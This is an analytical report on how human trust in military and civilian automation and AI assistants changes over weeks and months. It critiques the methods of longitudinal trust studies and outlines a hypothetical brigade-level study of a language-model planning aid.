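The soldiers could perform well in gunnery despite their low trust because they did many of the tasks by hand and were slow to adopt the new technology, even after substantial training. The scores therefore reflect the soldiers' performance more than the vehicles' autonomy. The distrust may also have been justified, since the vehicles had technical problems and, for safety, had to drive slowly in autonomous mode. In discussions afterwards, soldiers raised concerns about safety and reliability, and Brewer and colleagues add that the systems may not have made clear what was wrong when they failed.

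Results from other questionnaires were less consistent. On a scale from 0 to 100, robotic vehicle operators gave their cameras and other awareness systems an average trust rating of 25.9, while the averages for the other three roles ranged from 42.9 to 52.3. But on questions about the gunnery, scored from 1 to 5, the robotic vehicle crews were more positive than the control vehicle crews. Their operators averaged 2.97 and their gunners 3.34, compared with 2.15 and 2.66 in the control vehicles. The control vehicle crews had little to do with the robots during gunnery, which may explain their low scores.

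### What a trajectory would have added

Brewer and colleagues write that researchers need ways to capture changes in trust over time, but they published one average per role for the whole experiment. An average of 1.57 could mean that soldiers distrusted the vehicle throughout the month, that their trust was high until a breakdown and very low afterward, or that it started low and improved somewhat at the end. The Army might need a different vehicle in the first case, a particular repair in the second, and only more time in the third.

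The Army may have had the data to tell these apart. All four operator averages are sevenths (1.57 is 11/7, rounded), and all four gunner averages are sixths. If people answered in whole numbers, seven answers probably came from operators and six from gunners. That makes 13 answers, but only eight soldiers crewed the robotic vehicles, so some seem to have answered more than once.

If there were seven operator ratings for trustworthiness, only one combination of whole numbers gives both the published average of 1.57 and the standard deviation of 1.13: five ratings of 1, one of 2 and one of 4. The meaning of the 4, which is the middle of the scale, depends on whether it came from one contented operator, from somebody's first day with the vehicle, or from somebody who had just seen a fault fixed. A plot of each soldier's answers in order would have shown which, and with so few soldiers it would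 have been more informative than the averages.

Repeated ratings might also have shown how trust spreads within a crew. Gunners rated the vehicle's autonomous capability at only 2.00, although they did not use the autonomous driving. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the operators may have influenced them. If so, a gunner's rating should tend to fall after the operator's does. If both ratings fell on an afternoon when both crew members saw the vehicle stop, their shared experience would be a simpler explanation.

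The experiment also tested a way of following crews without asking them questions. Brewer and colleagues transcribed four gunnery runs and counted words related to perception, such as "look" and "heard". These generally made up about 6 to 8 per cent of the crews' language, but only about 4 per cent in the run with the lowest score. Since crews talk anyway, researchers could collect this measure every day for a month. But four runs are too few to establish a pattern, and the experiment compared word choice with performance, so it does not show that word choice tracks trust.

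### The follow-on at Fort Hood

In 2022 the Army ran a second, larger experiment at Fort Hood in Texas, with six control vehicles and 12 robotic prototypes across four platoons. It began with training in late July, according to the U.S. Army's *Cavalry troopers explore future of robotics at Fort Hood*. Aliotta (2022), in *1-7 Cav support Army senior leaders with robotic vehicles' decision-making*, describes about five weeks of training and reconnaissance exercises against an opposing force.

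The experiment would have been a good opportunity to measure trust every few days, but the Army does not appear to have published any trust scores. The closest evidence is a remark that soldiers were "starting to feel comfortable" with sending robots on dangerous reconnaissance missions, which came from a technician who maintained the robots' communications network for the Army centre managing the experiment, not from the soldiers. They may well have become more comfortable, but wanting a robot to go first into a dangerous area partly depends on how dangerous the area seems, and a soldier could be glad to send a robot that they expect to break down.

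Even with scores from Fort Hood, a comparison with Fort Carson would have been difficult. The soldiers and prototypes were different, and the Army had used feedback from the first experiment to help choose its improvements. If the average had risen from 1.57 to 3.5, the cause could have been better vehicles, more willing soldiers or easier tasks. Ratings from the same people at the start, middle and end of the five weeks would have been more useful than a comparison between the two experiments.

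The Army intended to collect numbers as well as opinions. Its stated purpose was to find and fix weaknesses before fielding the vehicles, and a list of faults is more immediately useful for that than a trust score. But one of the officers in charge warned that a vehicle that isn't useful and reliable will "rarely leave the motor pool". That warning concerns whether soldiers would rely on the vehicles over time, which the Army could have begun to measure by logging how often each crew chose the autonomous mode in the first and last weeks.

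### Two hundred hours in a Canadian aircraft

The Canadian tests used a small two-seat aeroplane with software from the company Ribbit that can taxi, take off, fly a route and land. A safety pilot on board could take back the controls at any time, and the aircraft could also fly with the pilot on the ground. From 2021 to 2023 the tests produced about 200 hours of data in summer and winter. Two pilots and three engineers rated their trust afterwards, from the recordings.

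Wang and colleagues describe the results with two lines. The first is the person's trust in the system, and the second is the threshold of trust they need to let the system carry on. If the threshold rises above their trust, they take over.

Suppose a pilot's trust in a system stays at 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the trust the pilot needs to use the system is 0.2 while taxiing, 0.6 at takeoff, 0.4 in the cruise and 0.8 on landing, the pilot will use it for everything except the landing. A questionnaire would accurately show no change in trust, even though the flight log would accurately show the pilot refusing to use the system on landing.

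The threshold was low during taxiing, when risk and workload were low. It rose during the takeoff run as the aircraft gathered speed and the pilot had more to monitor, and stayed high just after takeoff, when even a safe downward movement of the nose could alarm the crew. The test pilot's hand hovered over the switch that disengages the system. The threshold fell once the aircraft was high enough to recover from a stall or an engine failure. It was highest during landing, when the aircraft must lose energy while following a precise path, and fell again once the aircraft was off the runway.

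Trust itself changed more slowly. In the cruise, the software consistently gave a smoother ride and held its path more precisely than the test pilot did, and trust gradually settled at a higher level. One exception came when the crew had to rock the aircraft back and forth at increasing speed to measure how it responds. Pilots accepted larger and faster movements when they were flying than when the software was, although they knew that the software had finer control.

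The threshold could explain why the Army aviators studied by Ranes and colleagues used automation much more for some tasks than for others, even though their trust ratings did not predict their use of it. They may have needed less trust to hand over some tasks than others. Questionnaires that ask pilots how much they trust a system could also ask how much they would need to trust it to let it land the aircraft.

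As Wang and colleagues use it, though, the threshold can explain almost anything. They report that the test pilot sometimes took over during taxiing because the software drove too gently, and they show this impatience as a rise in the threshold. But an impatient pilot may trust the software completely and just want to go faster. If every takeover counts as evidence that the threshold was above trust, no takeover can count against the theory. In a fair test, pilots would rate both their trust and their threshold before each phase of flight, and researchers would check whether the ratings predict who takes over. Wang and colleagues accept that the field needs quantitative measures and controlled tests with repeatable manoeuvres.

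The 200 hours provide limited longitudinal evidence because the published curves cover single stretches of taxiing, takeoff, cruise and landing. They show trust changing within a flight but not from 2021 to 2023. The company was also adjusting its software during the tests, and five of the seven researchers worked for it. A curve for the same landing phase in each of the three years would have shown whether the pilot's trust was rising, the threshold was falling, or a hand was still hovering over the switch after 200 hours. The cockpit videos could partly establish the last of these without relying on anyone's memory.

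### Newer Army exercises

More recent Army research on armed drones and four-legged robots is better designed to follow individuals. Mezzacappa and colleagues collected data from 114 soldiers at six kinds of event. Eleven of them gave four rounds of ratings during a three-week exercise with a drone. At another event, 23 soldiers rated a four-legged robot and mission-planning software before training, after training and after platoon exercises. For one exercise, the researchers also spent a month with the soldiers, starting before the soldiers trained on the equipment, and recorded them planning missions, carrying them out and discussing what had gone wrong.

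Unlike the Air Force study and the two robotic vehicle experiments, one of the live-fire events assigned soldiers to groups that saw different levels of drone performance. The researchers divided 18 soldiers into three groups and asked about trust before training, after training and after use. Soldiers who saw good and bad performance can therefore be compared in otherwise similar conditions, but with about six people in each group, only a large difference would be detectable.

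Equipment failures also caused some trust violations. The event ended when all three drones had broken. In a separate test, an armed four-legged robot malfunctioned, so only four of six soldiers could adjust its sights and complete a round of practice. Because the soldiers had rated their trust beforehand, the researchers should be able to measure how far it fell. They had not published any trust scores by 2025 and were still processing the data.

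## Whether early impressions and novelty last over weeks and months of use

The novelty effect is a change in ratings or use that happens because a system is new and fades as people get used to it. It can raise early ratings, so crews may later lose interest in a system they praised during its trial. It can also lower early ratings, because an unfamiliar system is slow to use and its quirks alarm people until they have seen them a few times.

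Few studies last long enough to show whether early impressions and novelty persist, and even studies described as "longitudinal" can be short. Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, describe the longitudinal evolution of trust in automated driving, but each participant attended one appointment of about 90 minutes. Fer, Lafond and colleagues (2025), in *A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-Based Recommendations*, cite a definition of "longitudinal" that requires at least three measurements but sets no minimum duration.

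### Three explanations for the same curve

Suppose a headquarters gives 40 officers a new drafting tool, and their average trust rises from 4.0 in the first week to 4.5 in the eighth. The officers may have become less wary as the tool grew familiar, or learned that it is better than they expected. It may also be that nobody changed their mind, and the average rose because the officers who disliked the tool stopped answering the survey.

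The average alone can't separate these explanations, but other data can.

| What researchers can do | If novelty is wearing off | If people are learning | If the dissatisfied are leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plot only people who answered every time | The rise remains | The rise remains | The rise disappears |
| Give some people a less accurate version | Ratings of both versions rise about equally | Ratings of the two versions move apart | More people leave the less accurate version |
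| Ask people how often the tool is right | Their estimates get no better | Their estimates approach the true figure | Each person's estimate stays the same |
| Change the tool's appearance but not its advice | Ratings dip again | Ratings barely change | Ratings barely change |

The first check needs no extra data if the answers are linked. The second is the most informative, but no commander will want the worse version, so researchers may have to wait until two units happen to be running different software. The third needs only one extra question, such as how many of the last 20 summaries contained a mistake, and someone to count the actual mistakes. Real data will usually contain some of all three effects.

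### Familiarity without a change in accuracy

In *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021) separated the effects of time and experience most clearly. They asked 201 people to find houses that met a list of requirements, in three sessions two days apart. Participants could search 12 houses by hand or ask an intelligent system, whose advice was either always right or always wrong within a session. Eight groups covered every possible sequence of sessions with right and wrong advice. In each session, participants did two searches and then filled in the 12-item trust checklist.

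In each session, four of the eight groups got good advice and four got bad advice, so the overall quality of the advice never changed. Average trust across all the groups did not change significantly either (p = .88), which suggests that growing familiarity with the system did not by itself raise or lower trust. Trust depended instead on how accurate the system had been for each group, as expected if people were learning from its performance.

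Dropout doesn't seem to explain the result either. Of the 255 people who started, 203 finished. The analysis included 100 people from the four groups with a bad first session and 101 from the four with a good one, so bad advice apparently didn't drive people away. A bonus of £1 for each return visit probably helped retention. The trust analysis left out 26 people who never consulted the system. Excluding them is defensible because the checklist covers performance they hadn't seen, but some of them may have been the most distrustful people in the study.

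Behaviour also suggested learning. In the group that always got good advice, 77 per cent of people asked for help on the first search and 69 per cent on the last. Among those who asked, the share who submitted the system's suggestion rose from 35 to 89 per cent. Curiosity about a new tool might explain why people opened it, but not why they became more willing to use its answer. Software logs in a headquarters should therefore record both when people ask for help and whether they use the answer.

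A study of six searches over one week is too short to detect a novelty effect that takes a month to fade, but its result is a reason not to assume that every early rating is inflated.

### How long a first impression lasts

Tolmeijer and colleagues found that, among people who had only one good session, average trust was higher when that session came first than when it came last (p = .013). People whose good session came last trusted the system no more, on average, than people who never got good advice (p = .96).

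When two of the three sessions were good, the order made no detectable difference. People who had a bad first session followed by two good ones gained trust after each good session. Trust could therefore recover from a bad start, but one good session wasn't enough to make up for two bad ones. These comparisons use each group's average over the whole week, so they can't show how much of the first impression remained on the last day.

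Patricia Kahr's thesis, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), reports several experiments on repeated use, including a delivery-planning task with four sessions over two weeks. Some early experiences anchored people's behaviour, so they temporarily relied on the AI too much or too little after its performance changed. People also became more tolerant of errors as they got to know a system. Kahr warns that the trust they regain as a result may not always be appropriate.

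Fer and colleagues' study, which at first seems to offer stronger evidence that first impressions last, followed each participant for less than two weeks. The abstract mentions several weeks, but the five sessions were two days apart. In each session, the 53 volunteers looked for soldiers in 30 photographs. For each photograph, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's recommendation and then gave a final answer. They rated their trust before the first photograph in each session and after every ten, which made 20 ratings in all. The next day, one group saw scores for themselves, the AI and their final decisions, another saw six worked cases with the right answers, and a third saw only a ranking of participants.

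The team trained a decision tree to predict each trust rating, and its predictions were typically off by about 0.65 points on a seven-point scale. The participant's first rating was by far the most useful input. Without it, the share of variation the model explained fell from 70 to 52 per cent. Removing any one of the feedback measures changed that share by at most about two percentage points.

However, participants gave the first rating before they had seen any images, so it reflects their existing attitudes rather than the AI's performance. Someone who generally trusts machines will give high ratings on the first and last days, whether or not the first day influenced the later ratings. The model could also identify individual participants. Their identification number was its second most useful input, which makes sense only if the model was tested on people whose other ratings were in its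 training data. The first rating would have helped to identify people in the same way.

The finding therefore shows that stable differences between people are large, not that early experience with the machine has a lasting effect. Fer and colleagues don't publish an average curve, so readers can't tell whether trust rose or fell. They report that trust varied considerably more in the first session than later, and they left that session out of the model as noise. This greater variation is the paper's most useful result for anyone planning a one-day trial.

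### When harder work changes people's minds

Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, followed 71 students on an advanced software course in California as they used GitHub Copilot. About half had never used it before. In an 80-minute lecture, the instructor explained how it works and showed it getting things right and wrong, and the students tried it on a small task. They then spent ten days using it to add a feature to a program of about 23,500 lines.

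| | Trust rose | No change | Trust fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the lecture | 49% | 34% | 17% |
| After the ten-day project | 39% | 24% | 37% |

The second survey asked how trust had changed since the start of the project, so each row describes a separate change, and these figures do not show that a large early gain disappeared. Of the 35 students whose trust rose in the lecture, 17 said that it rose again during the project and 14 said that it fell. Average agreement with the statement "Overall, I trust GitHub Copilot" was 2.96 before the lecture, 3.08 after it and 3.15 after the project, on a five-point scale, and neither increase was significant.

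Average trust barely changed during the project, but 28 students gained trust and 26 lost it. This suggests that early impressions reversed for a substantial minority but not for the class as a whole.

Novelty is probably not the main reason some students' trust fell. Of those students, 54 per cent mentioned incorrect code and 31 per cent said the assistant couldn't find the right part of the program, both faults they had found in the tool. The question with the largest change was also about how well students knew the assistant. Their agreement that they understood it well enough to predict what it would do next rose from 2.59 to 3.58 in the lecture and reached 3.83 after the project. If novelty had inflated trust at first, newcomers should have gained more trust in the lecture than students who already knew the assistant. They did, by 60 to 39 per cent, but the difference wasn't significant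 in groups of about 35.

The students' work also changed between the two surveys. The lecture task was small and the instructor was in the room, while the project was much harder. Students who had started with the project might have lost trust on the first day. In a staff trial that begins with tidy practice problems and moves on to a real operation, researchers could just as easily mistake the effect of harder work for the effect of time. Using problems of similar difficulty in the first and last weeks would avoid this.

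The students used a spring 2025 version of the assistant, and programming tools have improved greatly since then, so their particular complaints may be out of date. People probably still find a tool's limits by giving it harder work.

### Growing comfort without results

Participants in the Google DeepMind chatbot study talked about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. Unlike programmers, who can run their code to see whether it works, they had little chance to find out whether the chatbot's advice was any good. Even so, Akbulut and colleagues found that ratings of the chatbot's usefulness rose as steadily as ratings of its competence, by a little over half a point from the first session to the fifth.

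Dropout is unlikely to explain the rise. The 108 people who left would have had to lower their ratings by about five points each for the average change among everyone who started to be zero.

The rise looks more like an initial reserve wearing off than an effect of learning. Learning is possible, since participants could judge whether the replies were clear and relevant, but their ratings of how appropriate the replies were did not change over the five sessions. If the rise does reflect fading reserve, then novelty lowered ratings at first.

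People became less reluctant over time to take advice from the chatbot with survey-based personalisation. Akbulut and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for this change, that the chatbot may have seemed at first to know too much about them. But after the first session, people whose chatbot could remember earlier conversations were also less willing to take advice than those with the ordinary chatbot, by 0.34 points, though there were no earlier conversations to remember. The researchers note that both personalised versions had different instructions from the ordinary one, which may explain that gap. If so, the instructions may also explain much of the reluctance towards the survey-based version.

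Growing comfort also led people to make more personal disclosures in their messages from session to session, and by the end they found it more acceptable to tell an AI system intimate things. Staff who get used to a language model might similarly become less careful about what they paste into it, and a trust questionnaire would not detect this.

Reliance can also become excessive. In experiments for a thesis on AI decision support, Zhang found that people were especially likely to follow AI recommendations too readily after repeated interactions, and that common kinds of explanation did not effectively prevent this. Designers sometimes add prompts that make users think before accepting advice, but de Jong points out that users may learn to click through them, as people do with repeated warnings. A safeguard could then look effective in its first week only because it was new.

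### What a flat line from ten physicians can establish

Corga da Silva, Romano and colleagues (2026), in *DR. INFO at the Point of Care*, asked 25 physicians and four medical students in Portugal to use an AI assistant that answers clinical questions with citations. The participants used it on five working days within two weeks, and each day they rated, from 1 to 5, whether it had saved them time and helped their decisions. They did not rate their trust in it. All nine researchers list the assistant's maker as an affiliation.

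| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People answering | 27 | 20 | 17 | 14 | 12 |
| Time saved | 4.26 | 4.10 | 4.06 | 4.36 | 4.33 |
| Help with decisions | 4.07 | 3.85 | 4.06 | 4.14 | 4.25 |

Only ten of the 28 people who submitted any diary entry completed all five days. Among those ten, ratings of time saved (p = .66) and help with decisions (p = .46) did not change significantly. Corga da Silva and colleagues describe the ratings as stable.

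With ten participants, the study would have detected a collapse in ratings, such as most people going from enthusiasm to contempt, but it was less likely to detect smaller changes. If individual changes between the first and last days had a standard deviation of one point, a simple comparison of those two days would detect a true average change of one point about 80 per cent of the time, but a change of half a point only about 30 per cent of the time. Ratings started at 4.26 on a five-point scale and couldn't rise by a full point, so the study had little chance of detecting an improvement.

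A flat average is also weak evidence about any minority of users. If a quarter of all users eventually turned against the assistant, a random sample of ten would include none of them about 6 per cent of the time.

The ten people who kept answering weren't a random sample, though. Someone who found the assistant useless one day had less reason to fill in its diary the next. The standard deviation of ratings for help with decisions fell from 1.17 on the first day to 0.62 on the last, as one would expect if the people who gave low scores had left. If 15 more people had answered on the fifth day and given an average of 3.5 for time saved, that day's mean would have been 3.87 instead of 4.33, and the ratings would have declined instead of staying flat.

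Corga da Silva and colleagues checked whether people who completed the final questionnaire had given different ratings from those who didn't. The average ratings for time saved were 4.40 and 4.12. The difference wasn't significant, but they acknowledge that the comparison included too few people to detect a moderate difference. The study therefore can't show whether ratings held steady or declined modestly.

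### Several years with an AI planner

Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2025) ran the longest civilian study, which de Jong mentions as an exception to the usual single-session design. In *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI*, they interviewed logistics experts who had worked with an AI planning system for several years, some since its introduction. The experts could list the system's imperfections but had come to trust it anyway.

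The planners' ability to say where the system goes wrong is a more convincing sign of learning than a high rating would be, because people still charmed by a new tool usually can't do this. But the interviews rely on people's memories of how their trust developed, and planners who hated the system may have moved to other jobs before anyone could interview them. There are also no first-month ratings to compare with later ones, so nobody can say how steeply trust rose or when.

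Frequent attempts to improve the system disrupted the growth of trust. This makes sense if trust depends partly on knowing when to check the system's output. Suppose a planner has learned that the software underestimates loading times and always corrects them. An update fixes the loading times but introduces errors in driving times. The new version may be more accurate overall, but the planner still adjusts the loading times, which no longer need it, and accepts the incorrect driving times.

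To protect their colleagues' well-being, the experts also overrode decisions they knew were correct. An analyst with only the software's logs would probably count those overrides as distrust. Recording a short reason with each override would prevent this mistake.

### What should carry over to military staffs

The three-year rise in F-16 pilots' trust concerns a safety system that rarely acts, whereas a staff officer may consult a language model 20 times a day. None of the longer military field studies followed the use of language models, and there may be no public study that has tracked military users of them over months. Any judgement about these users has to rely on evidence from civilians or older planning tools.

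The nearest military evidence is *An Experimental Evaluation of Computational Techniques for Planning and Assessment* (2015), in which military and civilian planners used computer models to plan international interventions. Their understanding improved over time and they needed less help from the tools' support staff, which suggests learning. Trust was about the same in the two groups and clustered around the middle of the scale. The paper interprets this as evidence that the planners neither overtrusted nor distrusted the models, but that doesn't follow without knowing how good the models were.

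The table gives a judgement on how far each civilian finding should apply to staff work.

| Finding | Direction | Likely to apply to military staffs? |
|---|---|---|
| One good session had more effect early than late (Tolmeijer and colleagues) | Persistence | Yes, especially where later evidence is scarce |
| Two good sessions made up for a bad start (Tolmeijer and colleagues) | Reversal | Only where staff can check the advice |
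| A third of students lost trust on a harder project (Shah and colleagues) | Reversal for a minority | Yes, if errors are as visible as a program that fails |
| Ratings of a chatbot rose over five days (Akbulut and colleagues) | Fading of early reserve | Probably, since staff also rarely see outcomes |
| Updates disrupted trust in a planning system (Kahr and colleagues) | Interrupted growth | Yes, and perhaps more strongly |
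| Physicians' ratings stayed flat (Corga da Silva and colleagues) | Unclear | Too little evidence to say |

The quality of feedback probably matters most. Where an officer can check an answer against a map or a timetable, trust should move towards the level the tool's performance justifies, even after a bad start. Where nobody learns how the advice turned out, the chatbot study is the better guide, and staff may simply become more comfortable with the tool. Both patterns could appear at the same time in different branches of one headquarters using the same model.

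The low stakes in these studies limit how well their findings apply to military operations. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) found only one study in its collection whose task was itself risky, dismantling vehicle batteries. In the house-hunting experiment, participants lost a 25-pence bonus for a wrong answer. With so little at risk, people can easily give a system a second chance. A commander whose convoy was ambushed after following the software's advice may not, so bad first impressions could last longer in operations than in experiments.

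Compulsory use could have the opposite effect. An analyst who chooses to stop using a tool after one bad day won't see it improve, so the bad impression will last. An officer ordered to use the tool will keep seeing how it performs. Because that officer can't stop using it, dissatisfaction is more likely to appear as low ratings or careful redrafting of its output. A military study may therefore report lower average trust than a study of volunteers simply because people who dislike the tool remain in the sample.

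## Planning a study across exercises and personnel rotations

At least one US Army brigade has used language models long enough that researchers could have tracked its trust in them over months. The 3rd Mobile Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division spent about a year building AI into its staff work and used it in a large exercise in Louisiana in April 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026). Three of its staff officers, Captains Lajeunesse, Palazini and Tulskie, describe the exercise for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Neither account includes trust ratings.

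The plan below is hypothetical, though it borrows some details from that brigade. It is designed to measure how a brigade staff's trust in a language-model planning aid changes over nine months, and how much of that change comes from using the aid.

### The timetable

Two brigades take part. Brigade A, chosen by lottery, gets the aid at the start, and Brigade B gets it after six months. Both hold ten-day exercises in months 3 and 6 and answer questions on the same dates.

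| Month | What both brigades do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Full questionnaire and standard task, after which Brigade A gets the aid |
| 1 and 2 | Short survey each month |
| 3 | First exercise, with two one-question ratings a day, then the full questionnaire and standard task |
| 4 and 5 | Short survey each month |
| 6 | Second exercise, with the same measures, after which Brigade B gets the aid |
| 7 and 8 | Short survey each month |
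| 9 | Full questionnaire and standard task |

Researchers measure baseline trust before participants train on or use the aid, because a good instructor can change people's opinions in an afternoon. After each exercise, researchers wait two days before giving the full questionnaire, so that a fault on the last night doesn't dominate the answers. A participant who answers everything gives 40 ratings during the exercises and completes six short surveys and four full questionnaires.

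### What to measure

An overall trust rating would hide how the real brigade's use of AI differed by task. Its staff used AI to extract tasks from the division's order, turn an officer's spoken plan into a formatted order and draft other documents. They did not use it to devise courses of action, the alternative plans from which a commander chooses. The brigade's commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, said that language models don't really understand three-dimensional space. An officer there might reasonably have rated the AI 6 for formatting and 2 for manoeuvre.

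Other units may use a planning aid for the job that Bell's staff kept for themselves. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* describes COA-GPT, an experimental platform for developing courses of action, which was part of an exercise in California in July 2026. Average trust in planning aids would not be comparable between such a unit and Bell's, so the illustrative study collects a separate rating for each task, such as extracting tasks, drafting orders and calculating travel times.

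Software logs record the time of each use, the task, the software version and whether the officer accepted, edited or discarded the output. They are more reliable than memory. Bell says that AI let the brigade send a warning order, which gives subordinate units early notice of a mission, in under half an hour. The captains say it took up to an hour. Bell and the captains may be describing different orders, and time stamps would show how long each order took.

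To judge calibration, researchers also need to know how accurate the aid is. After each exercise, an officer from another unit checks 50 randomly chosen outputs against the original documents. The officer's checklist can start with the errors the captains listed: wrong unit names, swapped phase lines (map lines used to coordinate movement), invented names for control measures, and travel times off by 30 to 60 minutes. Participants estimate how many outputs in 20 contain an error, and researchers compare these estimates with the error rate the officer found.

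At every full wave, participants do the same kind of standard task. They check a draft order from the aid, into which researchers have inserted a known number of errors, and then rate how much they would trust the aid with such work. This rating is the study's main outcome. The aid produced all the drafts before the study began, so software updates can't change them. The task has four versions of similar difficulty, given in a different sequence to different people so that they can't rely on remembered answers. Brigade B can also do the task before it has the aid, so both brigades rate the same thing from the start.

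Brigade A also rates a fresh draft from the current version of the aid. If its ratings of fresh drafts rise while its ratings of the old ones stay the same, the software has probably improved. If both rise, the staff have probably become more trusting.

### The comparison group and the model

US researchers would struggle to find a comparison group that doesn't use AI. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial language models, had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026, as Kelley (2026) reports in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. Commanders also have a reason not to wait for an aid, because the Pentagon threatens in its AI strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026) to review the funding of exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI. Brigade B will therefore have general chatbots but not the planning aid, and the study has to record how much each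 brigade uses the chatbots.

The main analysis fits a mixed-effects model to the standard-task ratings from the four full waves:

rating = person's own level + month + *a* × has the aid + *b* × months with the aid + error

The month term accounts for anything that affects both brigades equally, such as a change in the news. The coefficient *a* is the immediate effect of getting the aid, and *b* is the further change per month. A separate growth model for Brigade A's frequent ratings adds a step for each exercise, serious fault and major software version.

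Neither model can correct for having only two brigades, since one enthusiastic commander could produce the whole difference between the brigades. Sampling more brigades, rather than more people from the same two, reduces this problem.

### Why linked answers are worth the trouble

Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 points and each person's ratings at two waves correlate at 0.6. With *n* linked people, the standard error of the average change is the square root of 2 × 1.2² × (1 − 0.6) / *n*. With separate samples of the same size, the correlation is zero, so the term in brackets becomes 1.

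| Data | Standard error of the change |
|---|---|
| 40 people, answers linked | 0.17 |
| 40 people, answers not linked | 0.27 |
| Two separate samples of 100 | 0.17 |

Linked ratings from 40 people estimate the change in trust as precisely as ratings from 200 people in two separate samples, because linking each person's ratings removes the stable differences between people who always rate high and those who always rate low. If the same 40 people answer anonymously both times, the average change is the same, but the researchers can't show that the estimate is this precise.

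The advantage depends on the correlation. At 0.3, the 40 linked people would give about as much precision as two independent samples of 57 people each. A pilot study can estimate the correlation, and published studies could too if they reported it.

With a standard error of 0.17, a study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true change of about half a point. Comparing the change in two brigades takes more people, because both changes are uncertain. With 60 people left in each brigade at month 6, the smallest difference the study could reliably detect is about 0.55 points. These figures treat colleagues as independent, but people who live and work together are not, so the real study would be somewhat less precise.

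### People who are posted away

Staff officers change posts often. Two of the three captains were due to leave the brigade staff that summer to command companies. If a third of participants leave before each new full wave, a study that starts with 40 people will have 27 in the second wave, 18 in the third and 12 in the fourth. To finish with 40, it would have to start with 135 (40 ÷ (2/3)³).

| Share lost before each full wave | People needed at the start for 40 to finish |
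|---|---|
| One in eight | About 60 |
| One in five | About 78 |
| One in three | About 135 |

Assuming that a third of participants leave every three months is pessimistic if postings are the only cause. If everyone served two years and arrivals were evenly spread, about one in eight would leave each quarter. But people also go on courses, fall ill or refuse to answer. Among civilians, *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) reports that 114 of 149 participants, or 77 per cent, remained after a year. A brigade headquarters may not have 135 people who would use the aid, in which case the study should include the battalion staffs.

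The easiest way to limit disruption from personnel rotations is to start the study in September, after the summer moves, and finish by June. Participants who know they are leaving can complete a final trust questionnaire in their last week.

Replacements should join the study too, with their own baseline measured before they first use the aid. *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (2026), a study of AI-generated motivation, added newcomers to a panel that was already running. Before combining the two groups, it checked whether both had improved at a similar rate early on. The check is sensible, but with ten or twenty newcomers it could easily miss a large difference. Replacements on a staff also learn from colleagues who already have opinions about the aid, so the analysis should mark them as replacements even if they pass the check.

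People who leave the study early still provide useful data. If 135 people start and a third of those remaining leave before each later wave, four full waves produce 135 + 90 + 60 + 40 = 325 questionnaires. A mixed-effects model can use all of them, but an analysis limited to the 40 people who finish can use only 160, about half.

### People who stop using the aid

Someone whose posting ends in March probably leaves for reasons unrelated to the aid. An officer who stops answering because the aid is useless causes a bigger problem, since the remaining answers will make the aid look better than it is.

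Losing even a few participants can make a group's attitudes appear to change. In a study of museum staff, the panel fell from 23 people in 2023 to 19 in 2026, and both of its collection researchers, one of them strongly resistant to AI, left before the third wave. *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* (2026) notes that their absence may partly explain why resistance seemed to soften.

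Researchers often check whether dropout has biased their results by comparing the first answers of people who stayed with those of people who left. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) did so at a state transport department, found no significant differences in trust or three other measures, and concluded that dropout was largely random. But all those answers were collected before the pilot, so the check would miss people who started out as hopeful as everyone else and left because the tool disappointed them.

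The main remedy is to enrol people by job rather than by software account, and to keep surveying them whether or not they use the aid. Non-users get questions that apply to them, such as when they last used the aid and why they stopped. Researchers can also use the logs to identify people who have stopped using the aid and phone them.

Both brigades should also get the same number of questions. In the three-week trial described in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), chatbot users had to complete 12 sessions, while the group without a chatbot only answered a survey at the start and end. The paper reports that 15.7 per cent of chatbot users dropped out, compared with 10 per cent of the others, and that dropout did not differ significantly. However, the published test statistic fits a comparison of the three chatbot groups with one another.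 If the 1,400 participants were split equally into four groups, the gap between chatbot users and the others is significant (p of about .01). The group without a chatbot probably had less dropout because it had less to do.

Some people will leave the study anyway, so the analysis should show how much the result depends on their missing answers. Suppose 95 of the original 135 people in Brigade A left, and trust rose by an average of 0.5 points among the 40 who finished. If trust fell by an average of 0.21 points among those who left, the average rise across all 135 disappears. That possibility is hard to rule out if nobody knows why they left.

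Suppose records show that 75 of the 95 people who dropped out were posted away and 20 stopped answering while still in post. Suppose also that the 75 changed as much as the finishers did, which researchers can partly check from their final questionnaires. The 20 would then have to lose 2.9 points each to cancel the rise. Recording why each person dropped out makes the finding far harder to overturn.

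Corga da Silva and colleagues made a similar calculation for their clinical assistant. Their secondary measure of overall satisfaction was the percentage of people who would warmly recommend it minus the percentage who would not recommend it. The score was 81.2 among the 16 people who answered the final survey. Counting the 13 who didn't answer as neutral lowers it to 44.8. The team calls this assumption conservative, but the most conservative assumption, that all 13 would not recommend the assistant, would lower the score to zero.

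### When the software changes

When a planning aid gets a new model, trust ratings from before and after the change apply to different machines, even if the screen looks the same.

This would have happened often in 2026. Anthropic released eight flagship models and OpenAI six between the start of the year and 22 September, according to *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了*, by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026). That is an average of one every 19 days over 265 days, about the length of the illustrative study. Customers also switch models quickly. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reports data from the web company Vercel that give AI models a half-life of about six weeks. If the brigade moved off its original model at that rate, only about 1 per cent of its use would still involve that model after nine months.

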